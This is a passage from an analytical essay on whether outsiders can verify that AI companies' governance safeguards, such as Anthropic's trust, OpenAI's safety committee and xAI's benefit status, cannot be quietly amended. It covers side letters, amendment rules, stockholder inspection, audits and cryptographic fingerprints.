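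The exhibits don't show how much pressure the funding terms put on Anthropic, because the company redacted the important numbers. These include Google's revenue targets, the units of capacity that release Amazon's money, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Suppose Anthropic expects revenue of $104 billion in some future year, and delaying a model would cost it $6 billion in sales. The delay would also put the funding at risk if Google's target were $100 billion, but not if it were $80 billion. A reader of the redacted contract can't tell which case applies.

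Under the redaction rule, the only test is whether a term is material to investors. A revenue target may well be immaterial to someone valuing a company at more than a trillion dollars, but still matter to someone trying to judge whether it would make it hard for directors to delay a model.

Among the other exhibits, the stockholders' agreement deserves the closest reading, because companies usually put consent rights like those in the Moelis and Goosehead contracts in that kind of document. The investors' rights agreement is the next most important to read. An exhibit's title doesn't show whether it contains a veto, and press coverage of the filing has focused on the money.

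An investor that supplies a company's chips and brings in its customers may be able to influence the company without a contractual veto. Customers who bought through Amazon and Google accounted for 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a leaked draft of the prospectus. Anthropic warned that depending on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power.

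### Why nobody outside can rule out another side letter

Even a reader who had every exhibit without redactions couldn't prove that the set was complete, because side letters don't have to be filed and may include a promise to keep their existence secret. A search of the public record can turn up a side letter, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Contracts often include an "entire agreement" clause, in which the parties confirm that the document replaces all their earlier understandings on the subject. The clause is useful evidence, but it covers only those parties, that subject and the period up to signing. Amazon and Anthropic could sign a contract with such a clause and then sign a new side letter the next day. The clause also wouldn't cover an agreement between two investors, which Anthropic might not know about.

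Outsiders can rule out some secret side letters more confidently than others. A listed company that hid an investor's power to abolish its controlling trust would risk lawsuits and an SEC investigation, and its lawyers and underwriters would have good reason to look for such a document before the listing. A secret letter of that importance at Anthropic is therefore unlikely. A secret letter giving an investor early notice of model releases, or a right to be consulted about a new chief executive, is more plausible, because the company could decide in good faith that it was not material and not disclose it.

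At a private company, outsiders lack even this protection. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had published a clear account of how the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Nothing it had published about its partnership with Microsoft suggested that the two companies had also agreed on a test based on profit.

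## What an outside observer would need to judge whether a safeguard can be quietly amended

Anyone who wants to avoid being misled about a mission lock by an accurate but incomplete summary, like OpenAI's account of its AGI rule, can ask seven questions:

1. Is the set of documents complete?
2. Which document prevails if two of them conflict?
3. Who can amend each document, and with what votes or consents?
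4. Do those people hold enough votes now?
5. Must anyone tell the public about a change, and when?
6. Who could sue over a breach?
7. Could someone get the same result without an amendment?

### Finding every document and ranking them

An observer can check for completeness by listing every agreement the charter mentions, reading those, and adding any agreements they mention until no new names appear. Capitalized terms and odd exceptions are good leads. For example, loops inferred that Anthropic's trust was a party to the private Voting Agreement because a clause in the charter exempted the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from the restrictions on transferring its stock.

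This method finds only documents that some other document mentions. For the rest, an outsider needs a statement that no other agreement affects the safeguard, signed by someone who would be liable if it were false.

Second-hand lists of exhibits also need checking. Rijo counted 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration, but the groups he listed add up to 32. The missing one may be something routine, such as a power of attorney, and anyone can check the SEC's index to find out. Exhibits may also be incomplete, because SEC rules let a company omit schedules that contain nothing material to investors, as long as the exhibit lists them. An observer would therefore need to check the trust agreement for such a list.

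An observer who has the documents must work out which one prevails when they conflict. Under Delaware law, a charter overrides the bylaws, but the order among private agreements depends on their own clauses. The ranking isn't enough, because one document can weaken another without contradicting it. For example, a trust may promise in a voting agreement to elect whomever the founders choose. It can keep that promise and still comply with the charter, so a clause about conflicts never applies.

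### Who can amend, and whether they have the votes

An outside observer needs to read the amendment clause, the definitions it relies on, and the rule for amending the clause itself. Delaware's corporation statute stops a smaller vote from removing a supermajority requirement in a charter, but it doesn't do the same for private contracts. Suppose a trust agreement requires holders of 85% of the stock to approve a change of purpose, but lets the trustees and the company amend every other clause between them. If nothing protects the 85% figure, they can lower it to 51%, and a bare majority can then change the purpose.

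The reader then has to compare the required percentage with a dated list of who holds the votes. For a listed company, the prospectus and annual proxy statement list the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting securities. Anthropic's revised prospectus gave the founders' holdings, which Financial Express reproduced, as of 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the listing.

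These rules may not fully cover the employees' Class E stock. The SEC generally defines voting securities as those whose holders can currently vote for directors, and Anthropic gives Class E a vote "only on certain limited matters". If those matters don't include electing directors, an employee with 6% of the Class E votes might never appear in the table of large holders.

### Notice and lawsuits

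A good notice rule specifies who must receive notice, what it must contain, when it is due, and what happens if nobody gives it. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise to announce changes, much as OpenAI dropped its practice of supplying its governing documents on request. Securities rules are firmer because breaking them can bring penalties, but an amendment usually takes effect even if the company reports it late. The best protection for outsiders would be a clause in the safeguard itself that prevents any amendment from taking effect until, say, 30 days after the company publishes it.

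The notice also has to let readers see exactly what changed. The Oversight Board (2023) published a deed that lists each clause the parties deleted or replaced, gives the new wording, and attaches the whole agreement as amended. A reader can see, for example, that in one replacement clause Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual pieces of content. That is weaker than a commitment to follow them, and a press release could easily obscure the difference.

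Anthropic disclosed the trust's terms late in its preparations for the listing. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz reported on 22 October that the terms were still undisclosed, although executives had already met stock-market investors to attract interest. The company filed the agreement four days later, which left the public 24 days to study it before the shares began trading.

A right to sue protects a mission only if whoever holds it has a reason to sue and can learn of the breach in time. CNA notes that very few court decisions have dealt with public benefit corporation law, so even stockholders who own enough shares to sue can't easily predict whether they would win.

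In 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation doesn't have to get the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. The ruling protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission, but it doesn't help anyone force them to do so.

### The same result without an amendment

Of the alternatives to a formal amendment, a waiver is the easiest to miss, because the holder of a right agrees not to use it and the text doesn't change. Suppose a company can't release a model without its safety committee's approval, and the committee signs a waiver covering the next three releases. Anyone who reads the contract will still find the approval right and assume it applies. An observer would therefore need to know whether the rules for amendments also cover waivers, and whether anyone outside the committee must be told about them.

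Empty board seats can have a similar effect, because a right to elect directors does nothing while the seats stay vacant. To check for this, an outsider needs a current list of directors that shows who elected each one. Before Anthropic's filing, outsiders sometimes had to guess. For example, the company's announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment didn't mention that the trust had chosen him, so loops inferred it by elimination.

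An observer would need to check mergers, new shares and conversions separately, since a lock that covers one may not cover another. According to Head Topics, Anthropic's trust can't sell its Class T share, which rules out the simplest way for an investor to acquire the trust's powers. But Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone else obtains the share, so an observer would also need to look for the events that could cause this.

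A company could also leave a safeguard unchanged but move what it protects. For example, if the company transferred its best model to an affiliate with an ordinary charter, the mission lock would bind only a company that no longer controlled the model. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could not veto the transfer, but the directors it had elected could try to stop it.

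### The test applied to three companies

In the table, "Text" means the answer is in a public document or a statute. "Company" means outsiders had only the word of the company or its lawyers. For instance, until the filing, outsiders relied on Anthropic's summary of how the trust keeps its trustees from having a financial interest in the company. "Unknown" means no public evidence settles the question.

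| Question | Anthropic before its filing (early October 2026) | Anthropic after its listing (19 November 2026) | OpenAI Group PBC (September 2026) | xAI (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the set complete? | Unknown. The trust, voting and investors' rights agreements were private | Unknown. The main agreements are on file, but side letters may exist | Unknown. The bylaws and the safety committee's contract are unpublished | Unknown. Only the state filings were public |
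| Which document prevails? | Text for the charter over the bylaws; unknown for private agreements | Text, in the statute and the filed agreements | Text for the certificate over the bylaws; unknown for contracts | Text for the articles over the bylaws; unknown for contracts |
| Who can amend? | Text for the charter; company for the trust agreement | Text, if the filed copies are complete and signed | Text for the certificate; unknown for the safety committee's contract | Text. The board and stockholders, under Nevada law |
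| Do they have the votes? | Company for Amazon and Google, which had none; unknown for most others | Text for the founders' 50.1%; unknown for how employees' Class E votes are spread | Text for the Foundation's Class N rights; unknown for many other holders | Unknown. The list of stockholders was private |
| Must the public be told? | Text. No, though charter amendments went on file in Delaware | Text for the charter and bylaws, usually within four business days; unknown for the trust agreement | Text. No, though California's attorney general gets notice of some changes | Text. No, though the change went on file in Nevada |
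| Who could sue? | Company. Anthropic and certain long-term stockholders could enforce the trust | Text. The trust agreement is on file, and holders of $2 million of stock can sue over the mission | Text. The attorneys general, and holders of 2% of the stock | Text. Mainly stockholders and directors |
| Is there another route? | Text for the empty seat, which let the chief executive break ties; unknown for the Voting Agreement | Text for empty seats and conversions; unknown for waivers already given | Text for mergers; unknown for waivers by the safety committee | Unknown, though xAI didn't need one |

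For Anthropic after the listing, the most important unknown is probably how the Class E votes are distributed. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees are the main check on the founders. If the rule required two thirds of the Class E votes, and those votes were spread evenly among about 5,300 employees, roughly 3,500 of them would have to agree. If 300 early employees held 70% of the votes, those 300 would be enough. The clause would be a strong safeguard in the first case but a fairly weak one in the second, so an outside observer can't judge it from the trust agreement alone.

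At OpenAI, the unpublished contract behind the safety committee's approval right matters more than any gap in the certificate. The certificate has a strong rule requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, but it leaves the decision with the company's directors. The committee is supposed to be a separate check, but outsiders can't tell who may narrow its powers or whether the committee can waive them for a particular model. The company and the Foundation could publish the contract and the resolution that defines those powers without revealing anything about a model.

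xAI's record looks good on the question of notice, since the filing that ended its benefit status was open to anyone from the start, yet the news took about fifteen months to spread. A monthly check of Nevada's website would have caught it within weeks. For documents on a public file, then, much of the remedy is for someone outside the company to keep looking.

### Inspection by stockholders

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, demand to inspect certain company records, including some the company hasn't published. The demand must be in writing, under oath, and for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Since Anthropic listed, anyone who can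 buy a share has been able to try this.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and other informal records. The statute now lists the records stockholders can inspect, which are mostly formal. A stockholder who wants something else generally has to show a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is essential.

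The list is still fairly useful for investigating a mission lock. It covers the charter and bylaws, any agreement they incorporate by reference, board minutes, and the materials directors received for their decisions. It also covers contracts made under Section 122(18), which lets a company promise a stockholder control over board decisions. A stockholder who suspected that an investor could veto the chief executive's dismissal could therefore ask for the contract. Before Anthropic's listing, a stockholder might also have argued that the charter incorporated the Voting Agreement by using the agreement's definition of "Founders".

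Trust agreements are harder to obtain because the list doesn't mention them. If Anthropic's directors had to approve an amendment, a stockholder might find it in the board's papers, but an amendment that never went to the board might not be there. Stockholders can't inspect Founder LLC's records because Delaware's LLC statute gives inspection rights to an LLC's own members and managers.

A stockholder who succeeds in inspecting a company's records learns what is in them, but may be unable to share them with others because the company can impose reasonable limits on their use. Start-ups also often ask employees to waive their inspection rights when they receive stock, so the stockholders with the most interest in a private company's mission may be unable to use Section 220.

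### Lawyers' letters and auditors' reports

In an opinion letter, a law firm gives a legal conclusion to a named recipient, who may be able to sue if the firm was careless. A company that registers shares must file such a letter confirming that the shares will be validly issued. A firm could write a similar letter about a mission lock. It could conclude, for example, that stockholders with less than 85% of the votes cannot remove a trust's power to elect directors.

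That would be better evidence than a summary such as the one by Morley and colleagues, which gave no number that anyone could later prove wrong. But opinion letters usually assume that the firm has seen complete documents with genuine signatures, which an outsider may doubt. The firm also normally limits who may rely on the letter and has no duty to update it, so it could be out of date within a week.

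An auditor could check some of the facts that a lawyer assumes. Stein-Perlman suggested in his post for AI Lab Watch that an auditor could publish an impression of Anthropic's trust agreement. The report would be more useful if the auditor listed the documents, stated each amendment threshold, and confirmed whether anything had changed since the previous report. To look for side letters, the auditor could directly ask every large investor to confirm its agreements with the lab, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances.

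No law requires a check like this. CNA notes that public benefit corporations don't need an independent audit of whether they follow their missions, although some seek certification of their social and environmental practices from B Lab, a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's own assessment. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Its five headings cover AI safety research, safety practice and law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and shared benefits, but not who can change the trust.

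An auditor's report could establish that the documents contained certain terms on a certain date. It would be weaker evidence that no other documents existed, since a company and an investor could hide a side letter by lying to the auditor. The company would probably also choose and pay the auditor, unless the trustees or a regulator had that power.

### Redacted text and cryptographic fingerprints

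A redacted document gives outsiders the exact wording of whatever remains, so its value depends on what the company removes. Anthropic's commercial exhibits mark each gap with "[***]", so readers know where something is missing. If a trust agreement required approval from "at least [***]%" of the stock, readers would learn that a threshold existed but not whether it was 51% or 85%. A version that removed home addresses and prices but kept every threshold, definition and consent right would let readers answer most of the seven questions.

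A company that isn't ready to publish a governance document could still prove later that it hadn't rewritten it. It would run the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and publish the string on a known date. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. If the company releases the document three years later, anyone can run the formula on the file and see whether the result matches.

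If outsiders knew every word of an agreement except for one whole-number percentage, they could fingerprint all 100 possible versions in under a second and see which one matched the company's fingerprint. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and keeping the string secret until it publishes the agreement. It also has to keep the original file, because saving a PDF again can change its fingerprint.

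A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by the published date and hasn't changed since, but not that anyone signed the agreement, that it was complete, or that it is still in force. The parties could amend their agreement in secret and keep displaying the old fingerprint. An auditor could largely address this by confirming every quarter that the published fingerprint matches the version in force. Outsiders would then know that the text had stayed the same, but not whether its terms were good.

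### The case for confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to keep these agreements private. An investor who learns that a rival received a veto may ask for one too. A supplier who knows that the company would lose its funding if it missed a revenue target can demand better terms. The documents may contain private information about founders or trustees. And a hostile investor who read the amendment clause would know how many votes to buy, and perhaps from whom.

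A company can address much of the concern about bargaining by redacting prices and revenue targets while publishing the votes needed to remove its trust. An investor's veto is harder to handle because it is both a commercial term and a limit on who governs the company. Some private information raises the same problem. A rule about what happens to a founder's vote during a serious illness is a personal matter, but at Anthropic it could also affect who directs 50.1% of the general vote. A company could publish the rule without saying whether it had ever applied to anyone.

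How much publication would help hostile investors depends on who already has the text. Large investors often sign these agreements or receive copies, so secrecy mostly hides the weaknesses from employees, journalists and the public, who might press the company to fix them. A new buyer would learn something from publication, but usually can't acquire many shares in a private company without its cooperation. Once a company goes public, securities law may require it to file the text anyway. At Anthropic, the founders' share also makes purchased votes much less powerful.

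If every amendment brought headlines, a company might also avoid experimenting and leave a known flaw alone. A short delay before disclosure would help, because the parties could fix the flaw first and explain it afterwards. Even loops, who wanted Anthropic to publish its agreements at once, thought it was "not that bad" to wait a month or two for the stock-market filing.

The trust agreement that Facebook published for the Oversight Board has been amended several times, with no obvious harm from being public. This is only modest evidence that AI companies could safely publish similar documents, because that trust has no competing investors and nobody stands to make billions by taking control of it.

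### Scoring companies on disclosure

No well-known index seems to score AI companies specifically on whether they publish their governing documents. The *AI Safety Index*, from a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute that works on risks from advanced technology, comes close. Its 2025 editions graded companies on governance and accountability, using criteria that included company structure and whistleblowing policies. A company can do well on those criteria without publishing the agreement its structure depends on.

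Stein-Perlman's requests to Anthropic come closer to a set of criteria. He wanted the company to publish the trust's amendment rules, promise to announce changes, and make clear what was happening with the trust at the time. Anthropic appears to have published most of the amendment rules by filing the trust agreement. Securities rules now require some disclosure of changes, though they may not cover every change to the trust agreement. The company still hasn't always made clear which directors the trust chose.

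Anyone scoring companies on these requests or the seven questions would have to decide how to weight them. Suppose a company publishes nine of its ten governing documents but withholds the one that lets investors dissolve the trust. A simple count would give it 90%, even though outsiders couldn't tell that investors had this power. A fairer index might give no credit for the trust until its amendment rules were public, and then score everything else.

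### When a sound text doesn't bind

Even if a company's documents answered all seven questions well, the safeguard could still fail if the people with the power to act chose not to. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Directors who favoured a risky release could record that they had weighed the public benefit and found that the release served it. Kreps, the Cornell professor, also wondered whether competition, including from Chinese open-source models with fewer restrictions, would lead AI companies to rethink their guardrails, which they could do without amending any governing document.

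Much also depends on who the directors are. The Standard reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Both have experience with large organizations, but neither made his career in AI safety. Even if the company's documents give such a committee power over a release, they can't ensure that its members will recognize a dangerous model or be willing to delay it.

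The text of a safeguard still matters. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. But the motto had no legal force, so we can infer little from it about legally binding promises.

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told La Nación that Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Elon Musk in 2022 even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company, because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought it was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price, but they would still have needed the resolve to refuse him. In 2023, OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss their chief executive but could not keep him out.

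To judge whether trustees and directors have that resolve, outsiders need a record of how those people acted when they disagreed with management. The record might show whether the trust has ever elected a director whom the founders opposed, or how long a committee held back a model and why. Outsiders have at least some sworn testimony about delays involving OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic's trust already writes a closing commentary for the company's annual public benefit report and could publish such a record there.
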